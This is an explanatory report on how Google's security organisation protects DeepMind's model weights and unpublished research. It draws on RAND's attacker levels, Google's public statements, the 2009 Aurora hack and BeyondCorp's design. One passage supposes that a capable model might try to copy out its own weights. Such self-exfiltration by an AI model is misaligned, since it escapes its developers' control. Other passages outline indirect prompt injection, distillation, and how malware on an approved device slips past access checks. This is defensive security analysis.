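# How Google's Corporate Security Protects Google DeepMind's Models and Research

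## Google DeepMind, what it has to protect and from whom

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and a growing share of its other products. Google already ran one of the largest private security operations in the world before language models became valuable enough to steal. It built most of that operation to protect its users, paying customers and own network. Outsiders can only partly determine how much of it also protects the models and the unpublished research behind them.

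Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in 2014. In 2023 it merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its own AI research group, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that on 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the CEO title to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, the job covers frontier research, the Gemini models, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers. DeepMind is therefore a division of Google with no chief executive of its own, and it both holds the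 research and ships the product.

### Four things to protect

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is devoted to them, and Google and others have since adopted its vocabulary. RAND reasoned that all the expensive inputs end up in the weights. Training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million by an estimate that RAND cites, and anyone rebuilding the model would need the same computing power, plus the data and the know-how. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

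Nobody can revoke stolen weights the way a company changes a stolen password, because the copy works as well as the original and keeps working whatever Google does to its own. When a customer uses Gemini over the internet, Google can watch for misuse and close the account, but those controls run on Google's machines, and a thief runs the model somewhere else. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes the same loss of visibility when developers release weights on purpose. A thief can also train the model a little further to remove most of the safeguards it learned.

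The law offers limited help. A court could order a hosting company to take a copy down, and NTIA points out that large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, where there is a company to receive such an order. That might slow a criminal but would hardly hinder a government with its own data centres. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Google DeepMind had the same worry early on, and its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) lists ensuring that dangerous models "do not irreversibly proliferate" as one purpose of information security.

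The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal because defenders can detect or throttle a transfer that large. But Google cannot keep the weights of a commercial model offline, because the model has to answer customers at all hours.

Algorithmic insights have no such bulk. The term covers unpublished knowledge of how to build and train a model, held in documents, code and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study, include everything from new architectures to tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run, and give insights a five-step security scale of their own. Some insights amount to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit in a few sentences. The experts they consulted mentioned the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models,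 as an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. (Google researchers published that one themselves, in 2017.)

Stolen weights can be used at once, but a thief needs computing power, data and engineers to gain much from a stolen insight. A rival that has all three can use the insight in every model it builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date needs about eight times the computing power for the same result.

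Access controls also do little to protect what departing employees remember. By the time Hassabis stepped aside, Nolan reported, Google had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini and one of the transformer's inventors, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to co-found a company with other well-known Google researchers. These departures are not theft, and Alphabet is a founding investor in Dean's company. But the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered former employees one of the few ways that even the least capable attackers could obtain an insight.

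Google also has to protect the designs of its AI chips and data centres, including the circuits, the networking, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. These designs don't contain a model or a training recipe, but they could help a competitor build cheaper hardware or help an intruder find weaknesses in the machines that hold the weights. Secrecy is difficult for a different reason here, because Google has to share parts of its chip designs with the outside companies that manufacture them.

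Users' data consists of the mail, documents, searches and chatbot conversations that people entrust to Google, along with the files of its cloud customers. Unlike the other assets, it must be accessible to its owners from any device, anywhere, so attackers often get in through the owner's account, using a fake login page or malware. Much of Google's security work goes into stopping this. That work is very important to users, but it does almost nothing to protect Gemini's weights, because an ordinary Google account gives no access to the files that hold them.

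### RAND's attackers and security levels

The protection a system needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. For example, a system is at SL3 if it can probably stop an OC3 operation. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists each class with its rough upper limits and one of RAND's many measures for the matching level.

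| Class and level | Typical attackers | Behind one operation | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Staff need a second proof of identity besides a password |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights sit only on servers, never on staff laptops |
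| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4, SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, help from a state | Confidential computing: hardware keeps the weights encrypted or isolated even while in use |
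| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, decades of state infrastructure | Except for serving users, weights stay on a network with no link to the outside |

From OC3 upwards, each class of attacker has ten times as many people as the class below, and the budget at OC5 is a hundred times that at OC4. Part of RAND's answer is redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a strong attacker will get through some of them.

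Insiders don't fit the scale well, because a disgruntled researcher has nothing like a syndicate's million dollars but may already have a working login. RAND put insiders and syndicates in the same class because defending against either costs about the same, though it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. As a result, SL2 leaves out insiders altogether, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Google's own standard, Security Level 2+, adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government.

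The definitions of SL4 and SL5 allow for some attacks to succeed. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop "most" standard operations by leading states, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year across all their targets. If a company's defences stopped 95% of these attempts, to take an illustrative figure, 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since it only "could plausibly be claimed" that the system stops most top-priority operations. RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Work on it has since begun, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision of data-centre requirements for that level, came out in 2026.

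The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND presents its lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard to certify against. A company that claims SL2 is therefore referring to a fairly settled set of practices, but a claim of SL4 is harder to interpret because it relies on a disputed guess about what would stop the class of attacker it names.

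The 2026 newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI developers at roughly SL3, which is adequate against criminals and insiders but not against states. This is one author's judgement about a whole industry, and the lapses it cites happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about Google in particular. The essay also adds an attacker missing from RAND's five classes, the model itself. A capable model with access to a company's internal systems is in effect another insider, and it might try to copy its own weights out.

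### Google's security assets and the test for them

DeepMind does not start from nothing. In its 2023 response to the UK government, Google DeepMind pointed to Google's extensive existing cybersecurity protocols and to the Secure AI Framework, Google's published principles for securing AI systems. It was exploring how to extend both to frontier models, and was building on existing measures to make the theft of risky weights harder. The best-known parts of Google's security are these:

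- Mandiant, a company that Google bought in 2022, investigates break-ins for paying clients and sells intelligence about hackers.
- The Threat Analysis Group tracks government-backed hackers who go after Google and its users; Google has since combined it with Mandiant's intelligence work in the Google Threat Intelligence Group.
- Project Zero hunts for zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, in other companies' products as well as Google's.
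- BeyondCorp controls employees' access to internal systems by checking the person, the device and the context each time, an approach known as zero trust, instead of trusting anyone on the office network.
- Titan is a security chip that serves as a root of trust: it checks the first software a machine runs, and all later checks depend on it.
- TPUs, or Tensor Processing Units, are the chips that Google designs to train and run AI models.

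Adding up these assets can overstate how well Gemini is guarded. Two questions help to avoid that mistake, the first being whom each asset serves. Some protect DeepMind by default, as they protect every other part of Google. Others are available to DeepMind on request. Still others mainly serve outsiders, though they may also help Google's reputation. When a Mandiant team spends a month cleaning up a hospital's network, for example, the work helps the hospital, but it makes Gemini's weights safer only if what the team learns about the hackers reaches the people who defend DeepMind.

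The other question is whether an attacker would go through the asset to reach the weights or the research. RAND listed 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine categories. Several are what most people would call hacking: exploiting software flaws, stealing credentials, and breaking or bypassing the access system. The rest include physical break-ins, eavesdropping, tampering with supplies, bribery, extortion, and attacks specific to AI. One of these is distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so copies some of its ability without touching the weights. RAND's main point is that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. Even an excellent login system will not stop a bribed engineer who has a valid login, and securing the main copy of the weights does not protect a forgotten second copy on a less secure server.

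The route also depends on where the weights are. RAND distinguished five settings: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, public access over the internet, and operation by another organisation on its own premises. An asset that matters a great deal in one setting can be absent from another. For example, the Titan chips in Google's data centres do not protect a copy of Gemini on a machine without one.

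The evidence on both questions varies in quality. Google has published enough technical detail about some systems for an outsider to see how the protection works, and a few cases have left court records. Elsewhere there are only the company's own statements, such as Google DeepMind's in 2023 that it was hardening its defences against the theft of weights, which may well be true. Some of the most useful facts, such as how many people can read the Gemini weights today, are not public.

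## Who runs security for Google DeepMind, and what it costs

Three parts of Google help protect Gemini's weights and DeepMind's research from theft. DeepMind has its own security staff. A central engineering group secures the machines and networks that the whole company uses. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, runs a security business that works mostly for other organisations. Google has named several of the people in charge but has not published a full chart of who reports to whom or a security budget for DeepMind.

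### DeepMind's own security staff

John Flynn, who goes by "Four", is DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy. He started in May 2024, according to a SecurityWeek *CISO Conversations* interview from about a year later. He had managed Google's security operations team between 2005 and 2011, including during the 2009 hack that led Google to build BeyondCorp, and later held senior security posts at Facebook, Uber and Amazon. In the interview, he said that attacks by elite state hackers, extortion and intellectual property theft will continue, and that he was watching how AI makes attackers better at them. He did not discuss how DeepMind protects its model weights.

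Flynn's position in the hierarchy is only partly public. A DeepMind vice president would normally rank below Kavukcuoglu, the head of the laboratory. Google has not said whether Flynn also answers to the central security group. The reporting line would matter if DeepMind and the central group disagreed, for example over whether researchers may keep a copy of the weights on a more convenient server.

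The division of security work between DeepMind and Google may also be changing. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) anonymously that they saw the loss of a separate chief executive in August as a sign that Google was gradually absorbing the laboratory. They weren't talking about security, but a less independent DeepMind would presumably rely more on Google's central teams.

Raluca Ada Popa, a computer scientist at DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, also speaks publicly for the laboratory on security. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety and security for that model. Popa's conference talk, *Securing Gemini from Cyberattack Misuse* (Popa, 2026), covered how to stop people using Gemini to attack computer systems. The conference programme lists Popa's affiliations but no job title, so it is unclear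 whether Popa manages anyone who guards the weights.

Information about other staff comes mainly from biographies and job advertisements. Elie Bursztein leads AI cybersecurity research for both Google and DeepMind, according to RSA Conference's *Elie Bursztein*. Mikel Rodriguez describes leading research in a "Frontier & AGI Security Group" at DeepMind. In *AI Cybersecurity Team Lead, DeepMind*, Google DeepMind advertised for someone to run a team that stops malicious use of the models and improves Gemini's skills in cyber defence. Another Google DeepMind advertisement was for a research team that works on security and privacy problems in Gemini and Google's AI agents.

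Most of this work concerns what Gemini does, and very little of it is clearly about who can copy Gemini. For example, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), by DeepMind's security and privacy research team, is about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the model will obey them. Stopping these attacks protects the person whose email Gemini is reading, but it doesn't make the model's weights harder to steal. Neither does training Gemini to refuse to write malware. Work on the model's behavior and work on preventing theft are both called "AI security", so they are easy to confuse.

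Talks and advertisements are a skewed sample, because people who design the controls around the weights have good reasons not to give talks about them. Rodriguez's group may well do some of that work. The public evidence shows that DeepMind has security specialists, but not how many of them work on preventing theft.

### The central group

Royal Hansen, Google's vice president of privacy, safety and security engineering, leads the central group. In *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025), he told Congress that his team builds the technology that keeps billions of people safe online. He was talking about protecting users, but DeepMind trains and stores its models on the same infrastructure. He did not say whom he reports to.

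In its 2023 reply to the British government, Google DeepMind described some of how security work is divided. Central teams maintain the security systems, watch the networks for suspicious activity, review the security plans for networks and services, and advise engineering teams on particular projects. When someone finds a software flaw, the team that owns the affected system has to fix it, and Google tracks the repair centrally. Under that rule, DeepMind would fix flaws in its own training code but not those in a shared storage system run by another team. Security engineers with machine-learning expertise design fixes for weaknesses that are not bugs in code, such as overly loose access to a model.

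Hansen has defended building on Google's existing security. In an interview with Brunswick Group (2025), an advisory firm, he warned that some AI developers were neglecting the basics as they rushed to build new products, and that the industry should not throw out 25 years of work on securing infrastructure, data centres and software. Google's existing security is an advantage for DeepMind, which gets mature monitoring and staff that a young laboratory would have to assemble from nothing. But RAND's higher security levels also require measures specific to model weights, and Google's good general security does not prove that it has them.

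### What Google has told governments about the weights

The section of DeepMind's 2023 reply that should settle the matter has the heading "Security Controls including Securing Model Weights". The word "weights" does not appear again in that section. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected more attempts to steal models as they became more powerful, and that Google's central teams protect the infrastructure on which it develops, trains and stores its own. It then listed the protections:

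- A detection and response team monitors all of Google's products, services and infrastructure around the clock, and a dedicated team deals with insider threats.
- Several red teams, whose job is to attack Google's own systems and find the weak points, test for failures of security and privacy.
- Google uses zero trust, and "fuzzing", which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks.
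- Staff receive security training, including some specific to machine learning.
- Google runs routine audits, sometimes with outside experts, and pays outsiders who report flaws.

These controls are substantial, and the insider-threat team is especially important because RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insider threats. But none of the controls is specific to weights, and some protect the weights less well than others. Bug bounty hunters, for example, have only an ordinary user's access, so they can test Gemini's public side but not the internal systems through which researchers reach the weights.

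A year and a half later, Google answered more specific questions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that collects reports on how AI developers follow a code of conduct drawn up by the G7 governments. The OECD asks how a company limits access to unreleased model weights, and how it secures the storage of weights, algorithms and datasets. Google (2025) replied with almost the same sentences as in 2023, about central teams, zero trust, monitoring and red teams, and named no control specific to weights. Asked how often it reviews its security measures, Google described "routine" evaluations without giving a frequency.

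In the OECD report, Google named model exfiltration among the risks it uses the Secure AI Framework to reduce. It gave examples of its controls against prompt injection and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from), but no examples of controls against exfiltration. Elsewhere in the report, it mentioned security measures against the theft of weights under its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that ties protection to a model's dangerous capabilities.

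The repetition may be innocent, because companies tend to reuse lawyer-approved wording in government questionnaires. Google's practice may have changed a good deal between 2023 and 2025 without the text changing. Google also has a reason to hide details that would help an attacker. But describing its controls in general terms, such as "we limit access to a small number of named people", would reveal little, since RAND has published a long list of such controls. The two documents are therefore good evidence that Google's general security covers DeepMind's models, but they don't show what extra protection the weights get.

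### The Secure AI Framework

Google refers to the Secure AI Framework, or SAIF, in nearly every public account of how it secures AI. Hansen set out its six elements in his testimony:

1. Extend existing security to AI, adapting old defences where they fit. Hansen's example is SQL injection, a long-known attack in which someone slips database commands into a web form. The usual defence is to clean and limit the input, which can also help against prompt injection.
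2. Bring AI into detection and response. Defenders watch what goes into and comes out of a model, and use intelligence about hackers to anticipate attacks.
3. Automate defences, because attackers will use AI to work at greater scale.
4. Make controls consistent across the organisation's platforms, so that every AI product gets the best protection available without its own team having to build it.
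5. Keep testing and adjusting. Incidents, user feedback and red-team exercises should lead to updated training data, retrained models and better detection.
6. Judge the risks of an AI system in the business process around it, including where its data came from and how it behaves once people use it.

These six principles for running a security programme apply equally to a bank with a customer-service chatbot and a laboratory with a frontier model. None of them limits who may read a model's weights.

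SAIF also has a more detailed layer, which does cover the weights. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, by Curry and Beanish, describes a map of 15 risks, each matched to controls. One control is to minimise internal access to models and weights, both in storage and in use. For Google Cloud customers, Google automatically encrypts stored and moving data. Customers have to consider the rest, including rules about who may open the files and confidential computing. Encrypting stored files protects them from someone who steals the disk, but not from an employee whose login can decrypt them, so protection against insiders depends on the customer's measures. The paper is written for companies that use Google's cloud, and how DeepMind applies the same control to Gemini is not public.

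*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes Google's internal practice more specifically than the British or OECD documents do. It calls weights an attractive target, but the danger it spells out is that an intruder might alter them, not steal them. It also reports that Google continuously scans its AI training and testing systems and its "data recipes" for known vulnerabilities. If data recipes are instructions for preparing training data, as the name suggests, they are the sort of algorithmic insight a competitor would want. Google's detection staff look for attempts to exfiltrate AI intellectual property, along with more ordinary signs of a break-in.

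Grzelak and colleagues also describe how the security teams pass work to one another. Intelligence staff learn how a group of hackers operates and tell the red team, which tries the same methods on Google. The vulnerability team then builds automatic tests for the weaknesses found, and the detection team adds alarms for the remaining risk. In this way, an attack on another company could improve DeepMind's defences. The paper doesn't report how often that happens or whether a red team has ever tried to take the Gemini weights.

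### Hansen's testimony to Congress

Hansen testified on 17 December 2025 before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Homeland Security. His written statement begins with a section on securing Google's own AI, where a discussion of model theft would naturally belong. The section covers the six elements of SAIF and then "model hardening", which means training a model to resist attacks.

The hardening is almost entirely against prompt injection. An internal Google team uses automated red teaming to attack Gemini constantly in realistic ways. Google then trains Gemini on examples from these attacks, so that it learns to ignore malicious instructions that try to extract sensitive information while still doing what the user asked. Because no model resists every attack, Google also checks inputs and outputs and limits what the surrounding system allows. A separate AI Red Team carries out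 more complex technical attacks on AI systems.

Hansen never used the word "weights" in the testimony. He said that Google secures "all components of the AI ecosystem", including models, which could be read generously to cover weights. He mentioned DeepMind by name only as co-developer, with Project Zero, of a tool that finds software flaws, which presents DeepMind as a source of security for others rather than a possible target of theft by foreign governments.

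Hansen was addressing committees concerned with national cybersecurity, and most of the statement is about customers, hackers' use of AI and how AI can help defenders, so the omission of the risk to model weights does not show that Google neglects them. Still, Google's security engineering chief was explaining to legislators how the company secures its own AI, and did not mention a risk to which RAND had devoted a whole report.

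### Money and headcount

Google has committed billions of dollars to security, but no public breakdown assigns any part of that money to DeepMind. In August 2021, at the time of a White House meeting on cybersecurity, Google pledged $10 billion over five years. It bought Mandiant for $5.4 billion in 2022, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, whose software looks for weaknesses in customers' cloud systems.

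The pledge works out at $2 billion a year. Google said the money would go towards expanding zero-trust programmes, securing the software supply chain (the outside code and tools that go into a program) and strengthening open-source software. Some of that helps DeepMind indirectly, since its researchers use open-source software. But Google made the pledge two years before it announced Gemini, so the money almost certainly wasn't budgeted for guarding Gemini's weights.

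The acquisition prices are even less informative, because the money went to the companies' previous owners. Google paid them for the profits it expected from customers and for keeping those customers away from rivals. Gemini's weights would be no safer if Google had paid $40 billion for Wiz. The $32 billion it did pay is not comparable with the $1 billion that RAND allows for an attack by a leading state, because RAND's figure is the cost of carrying out an operation, and the price of Wiz did not pay for any security staff.

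There is some evidence that Mandiant's knowledge reaches the people who defend Google's own AI. Google told the OECD that its AI Red Team uses intelligence from teams such as the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which includes Mandiant's analysts. It is not publicly known whether DeepMind runs Wiz's software on the systems that hold its model weights.

Spending figures can also leave out what matters most. Several of RAND's measures cost little, such as keeping weights off laptops or limiting access to a few dozen people. Their main drawback is inconvenience to researchers, who have to wait for permission or use slower tools, and that wouldn't appear in a budget.

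Headcount would be a somewhat better guide, but Google does not publish the number of security staff at DeepMind. One recent figure concerns a different team, which does not guard model weights. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google planned to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind in early September 2026 and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. The plan caused concern inside the company that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models, including cybersecurity threats. That could weaken Google's judgement of how dangerous a model is, and so of how much protection its weights need.

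## The 2009 hack of Google and the access system built after it

In December 2009, hackers operating from China broke into Google's corporate network and stole some of its intellectual property. The campaign, which also hit many other companies, became known as Operation Aurora. According to later press reports, the hackers took source code, which makes the case more relevant to DeepMind's research than an attack on users' accounts would be. Google responded in part by building BeyondCorp, the system that now controls how its employees reach most internal tools.

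### How the attackers got in

The journalist Nicole Perlroth interviewed Google's security staff for a 2021 book excerpted in Literary Hub. By her account, Google had just installed new alarms across its network, and they went off so often that engineers tended to blame an intern who had wandered into the wrong system. One Monday in mid-December, an intern on the security team noticed something moving very quickly in and out of employees' computers. Within a day or two, the engineers concluded that Google was under attack. They called in Mandiant, then an independent company, and about 250 Google employees eventually joined the investigation.

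Mandiant's investigators found that several employees in Google's Beijing office had been using a Microsoft chat service to talk to colleagues and clients. Each had clicked a link that came with an abusive three-word message. The link led to a website in Taiwan that exploited a zero-day vulnerability in Internet Explorer, so even a fully updated browser would have been vulnerable. The employees' computers then downloaded malware that gave the attackers a way into Google's network.

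*Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010), an earlier New York Times article also carried by Deccan Herald, gives a similar account based on one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the investigation. In this version, a single employee in China clicked on the link. Through that employee's computer, the attackers reached the computers of an important group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, then took control of the developers' code repository. They seemed to know the developers' names already, and may have used Moma, Google's internal staff directory, to find particular people. They copied the code to servers at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company, without its knowledge. The raid took less than two days, and Markoff could not establish where the code went next.

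### What the attackers took

Google disclosed the hack on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China*. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that the attackers had stolen intellectual property, but did not say what they took. He wrote that they had also targeted at least 20 other large companies, and that one of their main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They had apparently got into only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but no messages. Google announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China, even if that meant closing its Chinese site.

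Three months later, Markoff reported that the stolen property included the source code of Gaia, the system that let users and employees sign in once to use almost all of Google's services. The thieves do not appear to have taken any Gmail passwords, but they could search the code for flaws that Google's engineers had missed and use them later. More alarmingly, they may have meant to plant a back door in Gaia, which Google would then have installed in its data centres. Outside experts thought this would have been very difficult, particularly once Google knew about the theft. Google declined to comment on the report.

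The Japan Times (2013) reported, citing current and former US officials, that the hackers had also gained access to a database with years of information about court orders for surveillance of Google's users. China could have used it to learn which of its agents in the United States were under investigation. Both this report and Markoff's rely on unnamed sources, so the evidence for what the hackers took beyond the two Gmail accounts is weaker than the evidence that a theft occurred.

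Drummond wrote only that the attack came from China, but Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, later described it as attributed to the Chinese government. Perlroth wrote that it looked like the work of a group of hackers under contract to that government. In RAND's terms, the attack was probably at least an OC3 operation, and perhaps OC4.

Source code was poorly protected at many companies at the time. After the attacks, researchers at the security company McAfee examined Perforce, a program Google used to manage its code. According to CIO, they found that it sent passwords over the network unencrypted and let anonymous users create accounts. These flaws had little to do with how the Aurora attackers operated, but they suggest that companies relied heavily on keeping intruders out of the network.

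### What Google changed

Within hours of the announcement, Google said it would add a layer of encryption to Gmail. It also tightened security at its data centres and on the connections between its services and users' computers. The larger change was to the office network. Walker (2022) said in a speech that Google's security at the time of Aurora had been "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Strong outer defences kept attackers out, but anyone who got past them had wide access inside.

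BeyondCorp was meant to fix the weak security inside Google's network perimeter. Walker and Hansen both present it as a response to the Chinese attack. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Google, 2019), a retrospective that does not mention Aurora, gives more mundane reasons. By 2011, more employees were working from home, hotels and buses, and connecting through a VPN (an encrypted link into the office network) was awkward, especially on a phone. Contractors in the office needed only some of the internal tools. Laptops kept bringing infections into the network. The attack probably made the project more urgent, but Google also had these other reasons to want it.

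*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) made public Google's plan to do away with its privileged internal network and put its corporate applications on the internet. Each application would be reachable from anywhere, but only by authorized people on authorized devices. Google built the system for its own staff, so DeepMind benefits from it by default. Google Cloud describes the version it sells to customers as a direct result of that work.

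### How BeyondCorp decides a request

BeyondCorp checks every request, not only the login, and the checks start with an inventory of devices. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (McDonald and Harl, 2019) puts the number of employees' computers and phones at several hundred thousand. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes the inventory in the most detail. The inventory combined more than 15 sources of data and took in about three million changes a day. Some of the data came from the devices themselves, such as the version of the operating system and the results of the latest security scan. IT staff entered other data by hand, such as each device's owner. Matching these records is hard because one database may identify a laptop by its serial number and another only by its hard drive, which a technician might later move to a different laptop.

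To tell devices apart reliably, Google gave each laptop and desktop a certificate, a digital identity document tied to a secret key on the machine. When a device connects, it proves that it has the key without revealing the key itself. If the key is in a security chip, an attacker can't simply copy it to another computer. A certificate that turns up on a second machine also causes a mismatch in the inventory, and the system lowers the device's trust level. The certificate only establishes which device is connecting, so a stolen laptop still has a valid one. Once Google knows about the theft, it can block all access from that laptop.

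A program called the Trust Inferer assigns each device to a trust tier based on dozens of facts from the inventory. Google (2019) described three main tiers: Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access. There had been a fourth, but employees couldn't work out which tier they needed. A device might get Basic Access by running an approved version of its operating system. For the highest tier, it would also need an encrypted disk and the latest security patches. The Trust Inferer recalculates the tier whenever the data changes, and the result usually reaches the checkpoints in under a second, although some changes take several minutes to enter the inventory.

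The main checkpoint is the access proxy, a set of servers between employees and internal services. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear et al., 2016) explains that the proxy identifies the device and then confirms the user's identity with Google's central login service. The rules can also require a second factor, which is proof besides a password. The best protection against fake login pages is a security key, a small device that the user touches to sign in. It responds only to the genuine site, so a fake page cannot collect anything that would work on the real one.

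The proxy then queries the Access Control Engine, which allows or denies the request. The engine checks a list of rules in order and applies the first one that matches. Company-wide rules come near the top. For example, a device in a low tier may not submit source code, and someone who has just left the company may not open anything. Rules for individual services follow, and mostly concern which people have access, such as which group of contractors may use a certain application. If the engine allows the request, the proxy passes it to the service over an encrypted channel. Either way, the proxy logs who made the request, from which device, and how the engine reached its decision.

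Central control also makes the system quick to change. When Google learned of a zero-day in plugins that came with its Chrome browser, its engineers wrote a rule that sent anyone using an outdated version to a page with update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

Most of this detail dates from 2016 to 2019, and some of it has probably changed. For example, Cittadini and colleagues were already planning to replace laptop certificates with another kind of identifier. The basic principle was still in place in November 2025, when Schiffman and Ghali (2025) wrote in *How Google Does It* that being inside the corporate network "grants no inherent privileges". In July 2026, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) presented what they call a new paradigm for enterprise security in *Going Beyond Zero*. Heather Adkins had helped lead the response to Aurora.

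### A researcher's two requests

Suppose a DeepMind researcher, working at home on a laptop that Google manages, opens a dashboard that tracks a training run. In its published descriptions of BeyondCorp from 2016 and 2019, Google covers its staff in general and does not mention DeepMind, so applying them to this researcher is an inference. The table separates the steps Google has documented from the details that are guesses.

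| Step | What happens | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rating | The Trust Inferer has already put the laptop in the highest tier | How the rating works | That this laptop qualifies |
| 2. Device | The laptop proves to the proxy that it holds its certificate's key | The method, as of 2016 | That Google still uses certificates here |
| 3. Person | The proxy confirms the researcher's identity and may require a second factor | Both checks | That the second factor is a security key |
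| 4. Decision | The engine applies the company-wide rules, then the dashboard's own | The order of the rules, and that services require the highest tier by default | That only the model's team may enter |
| 5. Hand-over | The proxy logs the request and passes it to the dashboard | Logging and encryption | Nothing important |
| 6. Content | The dashboard decides which training runs to show | That services can add finer rules of their own | That this dashboard does so |

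The researcher would notice little of this beyond an occasional prompt to sign in. Because the system checks every request, a laptop that fell out of the top tier, for example by missing a security patch, could lose access to the dashboard on the next click.

To run an experiment on a stored model, the researcher probably uses a web page or a typed command to start a job on servers in a data centre, and the job reads the weights. The weights may run to terabytes, so downloading them to the laptop would be impractical. This description of how DeepMind's tools work is inferred. The request to start the job would go through the same checks as the request to open the dashboard, since Google has documented that the proxy handles typed commands to remote machines as well as web pages.

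The job's own request for the weights is different because it travels from one server to another. Gonçalves and O'Malley (2019) noted in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* that such traffic inside Google's data centres "does not necessarily rely on BeyondCorp", although many systems use it anyway. The state of the laptop may therefore no longer matter when the job opens the weights. But Schiffman and Ghali document that services have to identify themselves and that Google encrypts the traffic between them. The storage system presumably also checks whether this job may read this model.

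Protection of the weights depends heavily on whose identity the job uses. If the job runs under the researcher's own account, the storage system can deny access to a researcher who doesn't need that model for their work. If a whole team's jobs share one account, anyone who can start a job can probably have it read the weights. It's unclear from Google's descriptions of BeyondCorp which arrangement DeepMind uses. Protection at this stage also depends on checks outside BeyondCorp of the servers and the software they run.

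### What BeyondCorp stops and what gets past it

BeyondCorp protects well against stolen passwords. An attacker who tricks a researcher into revealing one still has no device that Google recognises, and may lack the second factor too. An intruder who plugs a computer into a network socket at DeepMind's office gains almost nothing. Even an attacker who stole the master key Google uses to issue certificates could not get far by forging them, because the system doesn't trust a new certificate until the device appears in the inventory. Common attacks by criminals, and some by governments, begin in one of these ways.

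The access system offers much less protection when the attacker controls an approved laptop. Once a researcher has signed in, malware on the laptop can send its own requests, which come from an approved device and appear to come from the researcher. Osborn and colleagues describe two partial defences. If antivirus software reports an infection, the device may lose access to everything except the services that repair it. Logins on highly trusted devices also expire sooner, and the system checks more often that the user is present. But antivirus software may miss new malware, and a few hours can be enough for an attacker (the Aurora attackers needed less than two days).

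BeyondCorp would have made it much harder for the Aurora attackers to move from their first foothold in Beijing through the rest of the network. But they also targeted the computers of the Gaia developers, who presumably had permission to open the code. An attacker who took over one of those computers today could request the code as that developer. BeyondCorp is a real improvement because attackers now have to take over the right person's computer instead of just any computer, but the 2009 attackers apparently already knew whose computers to target.

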